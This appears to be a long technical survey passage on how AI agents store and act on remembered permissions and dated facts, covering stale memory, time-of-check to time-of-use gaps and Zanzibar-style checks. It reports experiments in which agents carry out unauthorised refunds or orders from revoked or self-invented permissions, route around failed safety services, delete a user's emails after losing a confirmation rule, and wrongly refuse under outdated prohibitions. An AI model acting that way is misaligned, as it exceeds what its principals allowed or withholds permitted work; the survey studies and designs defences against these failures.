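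When the prompt contained both the old and current statements, adding the year brought accuracy to at least 92.5% for both models, whichever statement came first. It lowered Qwen's accuracy slightly, from 99.1% to 95.3%, when only the current statement was present. It made no difference when the prompt contained only an old statement, which both models repeated almost every time. A date therefore helps a model choose between two versions only if the search has found both.

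### Why dates succeed where an instruction fails

These results are consistent with those for revoked policies. There, telling models to disregard superseded facts reduced unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, but the instruction didn't say which policy was superseded and the application had left the dates out of the prompt, so the models had to guess. When StaleBench showed the year, the models used it without any special instruction, and Qwen's accuracy tripled.

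This suggests that dates would also have prevented many of the unsafe actions, but neither study tested that. Shen and colleagues did not try a prompt with dated policies, and Murshed asked for short factual answers, such as the name of a cyclist's team. An old policy worded to take precedence over all others could still mislead a model that sees its date. StaleBench's years are also correct, and in a real store, showing dates helps only as far as they are reliable.

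In a test from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent's memory contained a warning against repeating a targeted discount, which a later record had withdrawn. When the prompt included the original record, a line stating its status, and the record that replaced it, six models' decisions followed the current record in 145 of 150 trials. This shows that models can act on a correction when the prompt makes clear which record replaced which. The test had no version without the status line, so it doesn't show how much that line contributed.

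Dates are harder for a model to use when a fact has many versions. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), the source of the "soft" keys described earlier, tested whether a small model could report where an object was after several moves. Each statement carried a number showing its order of arrival. The model was right in 97.9% of cases after two moves but only 64.3% after eight, even though the search had nearly always found all the relevant statements. When the store supplied only the latest location, the model was right every time. For a permission that has changed many times, filtering is therefore a better choice than listing dated versions.

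### When the marks are wrong

A filter that withholds outdated facts will also withhold a current fact if it is wrongly marked as ended. Zep used to mark some facts as ended because of a soft deadline, though its *More accurate fact validity dates* says it no longer does. If a user hoped to finish a project by June, a filter that relied on such a mark could have hidden the project in July while the user was still working on it.

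Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured how accurate the marks have to be. The test gives a model about ten memories per question, and each memory has a label such as "current", "superseded" or "expired". Vinayaka replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones and compared two ways of using them. One removed memories labelled as outdated, unless the question was about the past. The other kept everything but showed the labels and listed current memories first. The table gives the change in GPT-4o mini's accuracy compared with a plain list of all memories, from which it answered 62.3% of 204 questions correctly:

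| Share of labels that were correct | Outdated memories removed | All memories kept, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points |
| 89% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Showing labels was no safer than filtering. The current fact was always in the prompt, but a wrong label steered the model away from it. A developer whose marks are very unreliable would do better to give the model unfiltered records without labels.

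Whether filtering helps or harms accuracy depends on the kind of error as well as the error rate. Vinayaka tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with one kind of error at a time. At an error rate of 20%, filtering improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors left outdated facts in, but by only 4.7 points when they removed current ones. At 40%, filtering improved accuracy by 10.7 points in the first case and reduced it by 3.3 points in the second. Removing current facts does more harm because the model can't use them, whereas a model that sees both the outdated and current values may still choose correctly.

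A simple rule that ordered statements by date labelled 81.2% of the memories correctly, but filtering by its labels didn't improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy. The rule treated a repeated statement as a duplicate, so if a refund limit went from $500 to $200 and back to $500, it would ignore the last report and treat $200 as current. An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal such errors, which affect exactly the facts the agent needs.

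The trade-off may differ for permissions, because Vinayaka measured correct answers and not the harm of wrong actions. If a filter hides a valid permission, the agent can ask a manager while the customer waits. Leaving a revoked permission in the prompt could lead to an unauthorised payment. But hiding a current prohibition is just as dangerous, as the early version of the guard showed. An agent that finds no rule about a risky action should therefore not assume the action is allowed.

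### Questions that need the old records

A filter can also remove information needed to answer the question. Qin and Lu dropped a conversation excerpt from the search results if a later one superseded it. On LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions, this reduced outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 69.2% to 65.4%. When they applied the filter to all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. It fell most on questions that require adding up several events, such as how many films a user has watched, because the filter wrongly treated separate events as updates and dropped the earlier ones.

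A program can decide from the wording of a question whether to filter out outdated records. In Qin and Lu's test, this kept overall accuracy at 51.8% and still prevented some outdated answers. For an agent that takes actions, it is simpler to offer two searches. The ordinary search returns only facts valid now, and a history search returns older facts with their dates. The agent would use the ordinary search before issuing a refund and the history search to explain a refund made on 3 March.

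Graphiti returns ended facts deliberately. According to a Zep blog post, it rewrites them so that a search can retrieve "a cohesive narrative of events". For example, when Maria is promoted to senior manager, Graphiti rewords the old fact to say that she was a junior manager before the promotion. The wording then shows that the fact has ended, even if the application drops the dates.

Rewriting stored facts gives a language model another chance to make a mistake. When Murshed ran LangMem with GLM-4.6, LangMem merged the versions of a fact into short biographies, such as a racing driver's teams with their years. About a quarter of the top results mentioned years later than the test data covered, so the model had added material from its own training. Qwen answered 61.3% of the questions correctly from these biographies, compared with 83.3% when a smaller model had managed the memory. Some of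 the answers marked wrong may be true today. Even so, a store that mixes reported facts with the model's own knowledge is a poor basis for an audit.

### Conclusions copied from an old record

Filtering removes a revoked policy but not the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. Suppose the support agent reads the old limit, refunds $400 and saves the note "refunds of $400 are approved". The note is a new record with no end date, so the filter lets it through.

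Shen and colleagues tested this in Graphiti by storing the first agent's decision after it had taken the unsafe action, then giving related tasks to three more agents, one after another, with the filter switched on. The filter removed the old policy each time, but these agents still took the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of 356 runs. When Graphiti processed the decision like any other message, it kept only 22 of 358 decisions as active facts, and the rates of unsafe action were between 7.5% and 12.8%. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer deliberately keeps a log of decisions and lets agents search it as memory.

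A second agent that reads the same store as the first is not an independent check. Without a filter, a reviewing agent also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent did. When the researchers filtered every agent's search from the start, no agent took the unsafe action.

A filter added later would need a way to find the earlier conclusions. If the program linked each saved decision to the policy it relied on, it could flag the decision for review when the policy ended. It could also keep decisions in an audit log that agents don't search for permissions.

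### Filtering, dating or deleting

Deleting an old record keeps the store small and keeps the record out of every later prompt, even in applications that don't filter out old records. But deletion makes a mistaken update permanent. Qin and Lu tested 140 cases in which a user withdrew an update without repeating the earlier value. Their system recovered the earlier value in every case when it had kept the history, and in none when it had deleted it. Graphiti kept the old value but also failed every time, because it had no operation to make that value current again.

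Murshed considers overwriting the wrong method when the history itself needs to be kept, as in audits and disputed claims about a person. Filtering and dating both keep the old row, so an auditor can still find it. When the company must erase a record for privacy reasons, however, the aim is to remove the history.

For actions that depend on a single current value, such as a refund limit or a port number, a filter is the better default if the marks are reliable. It doesn't depend on the model using a date correctly, and it leaves more room in the prompt for other facts. Dates are more useful when the program can't determine whether two statements conflict, or when the task concerns the past, but the store has to return them. Neither of the two Mem0 releases that Murshed tested returned a date of validity, so a developer would have to store one separately.

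A program can also combine the two methods by withholding facts that have clearly ended and showing the dates of the rest. In the refund example, the prompt would contain "limit $200 since 8 March, last reported on 15 March", and the $500 limit would stay in the store. The program should also log which records it withheld and which it put in the prompt.

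## Remembered permissions and checks at the moment of action

The support agent's $300 refund on 9 March was over the limit, although its memory had not malfunctioned. The limit had changed the day before, and the report of the change hadn't arrived yet. For two days, even an agent with a perfect bitemporal store would have approved any refund up to $500.

The cause is that a remembered permission is a copy. The argument has three steps:

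1. The original is whatever the person or system in charge currently allows. Editing the agent's memory would not change how much it may refund.
2. A change to the original reaches the copy only through a later message. The message may take milliseconds or weeks, or never arrive, and until it does the two can differ.
3. On 9 March, the memory contained exactly the rows it would have contained if the manager had left the limit alone. A program that reads only those rows gives the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong.

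Adding more timestamps doesn't help, because they are stored in the rows themselves. Valid time could show the 8 March change only after someone reported it, and record time showed only that the last report was eight days old.

Advance notice of the change or a lease would avoid the problem, but neither suits a manager who has to withdraw a permission at once. The agent then has to check the permission in the settings system before it pays. This removes the delay between the settings system and the memory, but not the delay between the manager's decision and its entry in the settings system. If the manager decided on the 8th and entered the new limit on the 10th, a check on the 9th would also have returned $500.

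### Between the check and the action

A permission can also change just after the agent has checked it. This problem is known in computer security as time-of-check to time-of-use, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it in agents. The study examined 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later rely on it being unchanged. In the messaging tests, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between two such calls. Combining the calls into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds but didn't close it.

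Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when they lose permission partway through a task. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had started, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change:

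| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Without a signal, the agents often could not tell that something had changed, because their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Only GPT benefited much from the status tool, because the other models seldom used it.

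An agent that always checks for approval can still check too early. In another experiment, the program read the approval again just before writing. This stopped every write whose approval was already gone, but none of the 15 whose approval disappeared after the second check.

To close the gap, the service that makes the change has to confirm the approval in the same atomic (indivisible) operation, so that no revocation can come between the two. If a separate service manages approvals, it can issue a single-use reservation for one exact action, which the payment service uses up as it pays. Like a lease, a reservation can remain valid after a revocation until it expires. This method stopped all the unauthorised writes in the experiment.

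Ordinary measures of success can miss when an agent acts on a revoked permission. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a common test for agents, and revoked the permission just before the first change. Four models made the change anyway in all 12 runs. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy"

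*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that decides who may see or change items in Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other Google services. The system stored more than two trillion permissions, with copies in over 30 places around the world so that most checks could use a nearby one. A nearby copy may be some seconds out of date.

The designers mainly wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If Bob's next request is checked against a copy of the list that still includes him, he can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access.

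Zanzibar prevents this with tokens called zookies:

1. When Charlie saves the text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie, which encodes the time of the check.
2. The document service stores the zookie with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with the question. Zanzibar may use any snapshot of the permissions from a time T ≥ T_z, where T_z is the time in the zookie.

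Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so every snapshot that Zanzibar is allowed to use includes the removal. Google's Spanner database supplies the timestamps this method needs, which match the order of cause and effect across data centres.

Like a record time, a zookie marks a moment in the history of the permissions database. A record time in an agent's memory only shows how old the copy is, but a client sends a zookie back to the permissions system, which must then answer from data at least as recent as that moment.

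Some answers can still be out of date under this guarantee. Bob might still open the old text for a few seconds after the removal, because its zookie predates the removal. Pang and colleagues accept this because always using the latest data would require slow communication between distant data centres. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as those with newer ones. Zanzibar answered half of the checks with older zookies within about 3 milliseconds and 95% within about 11.

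A refund is more like Charlie's edit than Bob's reading because it changes something. Zanzibar checks edits against the latest permissions. AuthZed, which makes a similar system called SpiceDB, lets developers request the latest data for any check but warns that this is much slower. Even with this setting, SpiceDB uses a snapshot taken at the start of the request, so permissions can still change between the snapshot and the refund.

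### Permissions that depend on other permissions

An agent can lose a permission without any message that mentions the agent. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two versions. In the first, an organisation lets agent 1 export data, and agent 1 passes the permission on to agent 2. In the second, the organisation also gives agent 2 the permission directly. Both agents may export data in both versions.

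The organisation then revokes agent 1's permission, and the revocation cascades to every grant that depended on it. Agent 2 loses access in the first version and keeps it in the second. A memory containing only "agent 2 may export data" doesn't include enough information to tell which version applies, even if its dates are correct.

Choi and colleagues calculate how much such a memory leaves out. Suppose the organisation grants a permission to agent 1, which grants it to agent 2, and so on down a chain of N agents. Any agent may also have received extra grants from someone further up. These don't affect who has permission today, but each one can determine whether an agent keeps it after later revocations. There are

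N(N − 1)/2

possible extra grants. For ten agents, the memory therefore needs 45 yes-or-no facts beyond the list of who has permission now. If nobody could revoke anything, that list would be enough.

The researchers then tested whether models preserve this information. A model read a series of grants, revocations and expiries, eight at a time, and after each batch rewrote a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. It then learned of one more revocation and had to decide whether an action was allowed. The test used 96 pairs of histories with opposite correct answers, and a pair counted only if the model got both right:

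| Information available to the model | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The memory it had written | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact ledger of grants | 94 | 88 |

The exact ledger always fit within the token limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the poor results with the models' own memories. Some memories kept a grant but left out the grant it depended on. Others contained what was needed, but the model misread them. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's memories passed a set of checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

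GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly from full histories and none from 256-token extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical but had opposite correct answers, so no model could have answered both correctly. The same problem arises in the third step of the argument about copies.

Four other models each answered 15 or 16 of 16 pairs correctly when a trusted ledger supplied the current decision alongside such an extract. With the extract alone, they answered at most two correctly. The ledger in effect gave them the answer, but the result shows that they would use it.

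A gate that blocks unauthorised actions works whether or not the model uses the answer from a permission check. In two sets of 128 runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions per set. All eight went through without the gate and none with it. The gate did not improve Qwen's decisions, and someone still has to maintain the ledger it relies on.

### Permissions that nobody granted

A model that writes its own memory can also record permissions that never existed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measures this with a test called EAL-Bench. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the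 permission, but the model adds refreshments to the buyer's permission in memory. When the buyer asks for $6,000 of refreshments, the agent places the order.

Seven models wrote memories for tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Two others then acted on requests using only those memories. Both had made no errors when given correct ones. These are averages over the three fields:

| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
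|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the full history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Most agent memories update in steps, and this method did worst with structured records. In the worst field, the records wrongly showed 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted. Agents acted on such false permissions in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the memory, agents carried out just 1 of 390 of these requests, so the memory was the cause.

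In procurement and finance, most errors occurred because the models mistook a mention of a permission for a new grant. In a separate set of procurement histories, false permissions rose from 0.5% to 17.5% of unauthorised requests when the history repeated an old permission twice. In cybersecurity, the errors usually came from failed updates. If a model wrote a revocation in an invalid format twice, the program kept the previous memory, with the old permission still active.

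Valid time and record time would not have corrected either error. If the model mistakes a mention for a grant, the false grant gets a later start date than the real permission, so a rule that prefers the latest start date would choose the false one. A revocation that never enters the store has no dates to compare.

The defences Cerruti and colleagues tried had drawbacks. Keeping only records whose cited sources all had authority cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3% but also cut authorised actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding from the full history worked better, though the benefit could disappear quickly. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The histories were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often working agents invent permissions.

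### A correct link to a withdrawn source

A developer might store a link to the original source with each memory so that the agent can verify it. Nakayashiki tested how agents use such links when they can't follow all of them. An agent inherited six one-line memories and could open the source records for only two before making a decision. One memory prohibited repeating a targeted discount, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition.

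The link was correct throughout, because the memory did come from the record it pointed to. But neither the memory nor the link showed the withdrawal. If the agent opened the link, the archive returned both the old record and its replacement, so one check would have been enough.

The models opened that link in only about a fifth of the runs. When the prohibition had been withdrawn, about three quarters of their decisions still followed it. When the memory described the discount without the prohibition, they opened the link about 70% of the time. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a firm rule may seem to need no checking.

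Using one of the two checks on the outdated prohibition raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 61 to 89 percentage points across seven runs. Showing the date of the latest source record beside every memory did not measurably help. Three of the six memories had newer records, and a date doesn't show which change matters. An instruction to prefer memories that limit one of the possible actions raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. But that test favoured the instruction, because the outdated prohibition concerned the most tempting action.

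These agents wrongly held back, whereas an agent relying on an outdated permission does something it is no longer allowed to do. A check that runs only when an agent attempts an action can't catch an outdated prohibition, because the agent never makes the attempt. The support agent made this kind of error when it refused a $150 refund on 12 March, so it should also check the current limit before it refuses a customer.

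### When a live check is slow, unavailable or impossible

Delay is a weak reason to skip a live check when a computer system manages the permission. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking the approval, reserving the action and writing the change together typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds between an agent's tool calls. Delay matters more when a search has to check hundreds of documents, and permissions a few seconds old are usually acceptable there. It also matters when the only way to check is to ask a manager, who may take hours to reply.

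An unavailable check is more serious, because an agent may look for a way around it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made services such as file scanning, backup and access checks fail while agents were working. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent continued without the protection it had lost. The researchers' gate, which repeats the authorisation check at the moment of action, rejected all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority. The payment service, not the agent, should therefore make the final decision. During an outage, the shop could hold large refunds and allow small ones under the last confirmed limit, accepting that some of those may be wrong.

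The objection is strongest for consent given in conversation. If a user writes "go ahead and book it", the conversation is the original record, and no permissions system has an entry for the agent to look up. As long as the user makes every change in the same conversation, and the program stores it before acting again, the memory can stay current. But the user may cancel through another app or change their mind without saying so, and then the agent can check for current consent only by asking.

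The program also has to preserve what the user agreed to. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a method in which a "yes" counts only for the action the program showed the user. If the user approves two bookings and then changes the price limit for one, the other approval is unaffected. The program checks again before it books, so a withdrawn approval no longer counts. But a change can still happen between this check and the moment an outside service acts, and withdrawing approval later doesn't undo a completed booking.

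Losing an instruction can be as harmful as keeping an outdated one. Cerruti and colleagues cite an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026, the agent lost this instruction when the program condensed its context, and then deleted over two hundred messages that it should only have reviewed.

Memory should also record who gave the consent. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared histories in which the same statement came from either the user or an unauthorised source. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory method and model, the program sometimes stored the unauthorised statement as though it had the user's authority. In an end-to-end test, adding a label for the source's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0%, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. The label can't show whether the user has since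 withdrawn consent.

### What to store about a permission

An agent still needs to remember that a permission exists, where to confirm it and what it covers. For the refund limit, a useful record would contain:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the authority | The entry for the support agent's refund limit in the shop's settings | Check the current limit before paying or refusing |
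| Source of the grant | The manager, under authority from the shop's owner | Find permissions that end when the manager leaves |
| Scope | Refunds to this shop's customers, up to the limit | Reject actions that the permission doesn't cover |
| Expiry | One day after the last confirmation | Limit reliance on the record during an outage |
| Last known value, with both times | $200 since 8 March, reported on 15 March | Plan ahead and explain past decisions |

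The pointer should identify the permission without granting it. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential, such as an access token, can keep working long after the user meant it to expire.

An approval's scope matters as much as its dates. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't shown the user. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the proportions may differ in other products.

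The program also has to check that a single approval is both active and for the current version. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. An approval for version 7 is still active, but the manager has revoked the approval for version 8. A program that checks the two conditions separately will find an active approval and an approval for the current version, even though no active approval covers version 8.

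The agent can use the last known value for planning. If a customer asks for a $900 refund, the agent can check the last known limit and contact the manager before promising anything. An outdated value might lead the agent to message the manager unnecessarily, but it would not authorise a payment.

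## How well language models use dates and updated facts

Suppose the support agent's prompt contains the line "limit $200 since 8 March, last reported on 15 March". Those dates prevent a wrong refund only if the model uses them properly. This takes four abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another:

- Computing with dates: if a message from Monday, 9 March says that the billing service moved "last Friday", it moved on 6 March.
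- Ordering events: an email that arrives today may describe a change from January, which came before the change in March.
- Choosing the value valid at a given time: if the limit was $500 from 1 March and $200 from 8 March, the limit on 9 March was $200.
- Acting on that value unprompted: a customer asks for $400 back and doesn't mention a limit, but the agent should still apply it.

### How researchers test these abilities

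The older tests mostly cover the first three abilities and use short texts. TimeQA, from 2021, contains questions whose answers depend on the date, such as which team a player belonged to in a given year. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) divides temporal reasoning into arithmetic, such as durations and time zones, and semantics, such as which of two events came first.

Later work found little support for this division. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on one kind of task at a time. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but changed by only −3.2 to +1.1 points on another dataset of the same kind. Success on these tests also depended more on background knowledge than on calculation or logic. High scores are therefore a poor predictor of how a model will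 handle a fact it can't have learned in training, such as a shop's refund limit.

Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *TReMu*, came closer to an agent's memory with 600 multiple-choice questions about long dialogues. The questions ask when something happened, which of two events came first, or how much time passed between them. Speakers often give dates indirectly, as in "last Friday". The table shows how GPT-4o did with different versions of the dialogue:

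| What GPT-4o received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | 29.8% |
| Whole dialogue, with an instruction to reason step by step | 61.7% |
| Ordinary summaries of each session, same instruction | 41.7% |
| Summaries listing events by date, same instruction | 71.5% |
| Summaries listing events by date, with Python code for the calculations | 77.7% |

GPT-4o is from 2024, so these scores don't describe current models. The gap of almost 30 points between the two kinds of summary is still evidence that a memory system should work out event dates when it stores a conversation. But all the questions were about time, so the gap doesn't show how often dates prevent outdated answers to other questions.

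### Date arithmetic and the order of events

Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, tested simple calculations. In one task, the model adds 250 days to a date. In another, it has to say whether somebody who needs 250 days to prepare for an event on 27 August 2028 will be ready if they start on 2 January. (They won't.) The ranges below show the lowest and highest accuracy across eight or nine ways of wording the prompt, with 100 questions for each:

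| Model | Adding 250 days | Meeting a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24–100% | 99–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| GPT-5 | 88–97% | 60–86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no result | 54–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67–85% | 50–99% |

On the deadline questions, where guessing would score 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54% to 68% with the five prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning and 100% with the three that did. The models tested are about a year old or more, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But a few lines of ordinary code can add 250 days to a date without error, so an agent has no reason to leave this calculation to the model.

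Language models use dates more accurately when the prompt states them than when the models must look them up. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) tested models on 600 puzzles that combine historical events with calendar conditions, such as a weekday. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of them. When the researchers replaced each indirect clue with the dates it implied, GPT-5 solved 84.7%. Web search also helped, but models nearly always did best with the dates written out. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell sharply for rarer calendars and less common languages. An agent's memory should therefore store dates in one standard format.

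In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 stories with few dates to test how well models order events. Five models had to state how every pair of events in a story was related in time, such as whether one came before, happened during or overlapped the other. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correctly classified 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with the 59.4% it would have got right by always answering "before". It left 40% of all pairs without a usable answer. This was more a formatting problem than a failure to understand time, since most of these answers were lost when one extra or missing symbol made a whole row of a large table unreadable.

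When the models gave an answer, they almost never recognised partial overlaps, and they made the most errors on flashbacks, where the text mentions the later event first. A late report has the same structure as a flashback. If the store has a start date for each value, the program can compare dates instead of asking a model to work out the order from prose. The test did not include the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

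### When the model uses the wrong date

A bitemporal record has two kinds of date, and a model may confuse them. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of Wikipedia revisions. Each revision had the date somebody wrote it and the date a program collected it. The collection date works like a record time.

In one pair, an older revision lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question is about 16 July 2025, which is after the newer revision, so the answer is Boston. In one version of the prompt, the program collected the newer revision on 16 July and the older one on 17 July. The other version swaps only these two collection dates.

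On 595 such pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3% because it often switched to the older revision when that revision's collection date matched the date in the question. Explicitly telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points in a test on 128 pages. Swapping dates far from the one in the question had much less effect.

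The two strongest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects. Letting Qwen3.5 reason before it answered reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points.

An agent can easily run into this problem if it reads the January handbook page on 20 March and someone asks for the limit on 20 March, because the page's record time matches the date in the question. For ordinary questions about the current value, a developer using a smaller model should therefore keep record time in the store and show only valid time in the prompt. The prompt then lacks the "last reported" date, but the program can check the age of the evidence and tell the model only whether the value needs confirmation.

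### Finding the candidates and choosing among them

When an agent gives an old value although the search found the new one, it's tempting to conclude that the model can't tell which is newer. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this explanation on FactConsolidation, a task with numbered facts in which a higher number means a newer fact. GPT-4o mini received the same ten search results under each of three methods:

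1. It answered the question directly.
2. It listed every fact that matched the question, with its number, and then chose the newest in a separate step.
3. It made the same kind of list, and ordinary code chose the highest number.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.2% | 61% |
| List, then the model chooses | 76.0% | 82% |
| List, then code chooses | 78.0% | 82% |

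Replacing the model's direct answer with a list of statements and code that chooses from it raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average. Using code instead of the model to make the choice accounts for only 2.0 of those points, and for none with the longest history. So the model could usually pick the higher number once it had a clean list. Its main difficulty was finding the statements about the right fact, ignoring the rest, applying the rule and writing an answer all at the same time.

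Not all of the other 8.8 points come from making a list, because the direct method also used a different prompt and a setting that made its output more random. The task is also easy in one respect, because a fact usually has only two versions. With more versions, choosing the latest can become hard in itself, as it did for the small model in Qin and Lu's test.

The method answered 26 of 45 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval correctly, compared with 29 for direct answers. For some of those questions, the correct answer was something other than the newest value, such as the previous one or a total over several events. Code is still the better choice for a refund limit, where the agent needs exactly one current value, because code gives the same result every time and a reviewer can check the rule.

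Poikarayil and colleagues used the same task to measure how much damage one outdated statement does. For 74 questions, they gave the model the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. They told the model in the prompt that higher numbers replace lower ones.

| Model | Newest statement and three unrelated ones | Outdated version replaces one unrelated statement |
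|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 new errors repeated the outdated value. But the "new" facts in this task are invented and often absurd. For example, the task lists Thomas Kyd as the current author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated answer, Pierre Beaumarchais, is the real author. The models may have given the old value because it was in their training data. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) cites earlier research in which models, especially larger ones, relied on their training when the prompt contained evidence on both sides. A shop's refund limit would not be in the training data, so there could be fewer errors of this kind.

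### Larger models and notes that look new

Hu and Ramachandran tested how reliance on an outdated note varies with model size. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 300 short scenarios, each with three possible actions. In half of the scenarios, memory was the only source of the answer, as with the request "book my usual airline". When the note in these scenarios was out of date, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the note, so this is hardly a failure of judgement.

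In the other half, the prompt also contains the correct value from an authoritative source. A calendar might list a meeting in Room B, for example, while an old note says Room A. The table shows how often the models followed the note, and how accurate they were when the researchers presented the conflict in three different ways:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
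| Followed a note made to look newest | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Accuracy, both values unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Accuracy, both values with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy, outdated value removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note but often followed one dated later than the calendar. A one-day difference was enough to produce this effect. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models are more exposed because they read dates more accurately, although they didn't isolate the cause. They also defined the calendar as always correct. In real use, a genuinely newer note might be a correction, and following it would then be sensible.

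The result means that a false date in agent memory can do more harm when the model reads dates well. If a program stamps the January handbook page with its arrival date, a model that follows dates will consistently choose the wrong limit, while one that ignores them may choose the right one by luck. The last two rows also support filtering, since removing the old value worked at every model size and showing dates worked well only for the larger models.

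Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, also followed notes with later dates more often. The largest model in this test had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in larger models.

### From the prompt to the action

Most of these tests end with an answer, but *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested what agents did with tools in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund but leave the payment for later. They change the amount in a second session, and in a third the customer asks for the refund without saying how much it is. The agent succeeds only if it pays the latest amount.

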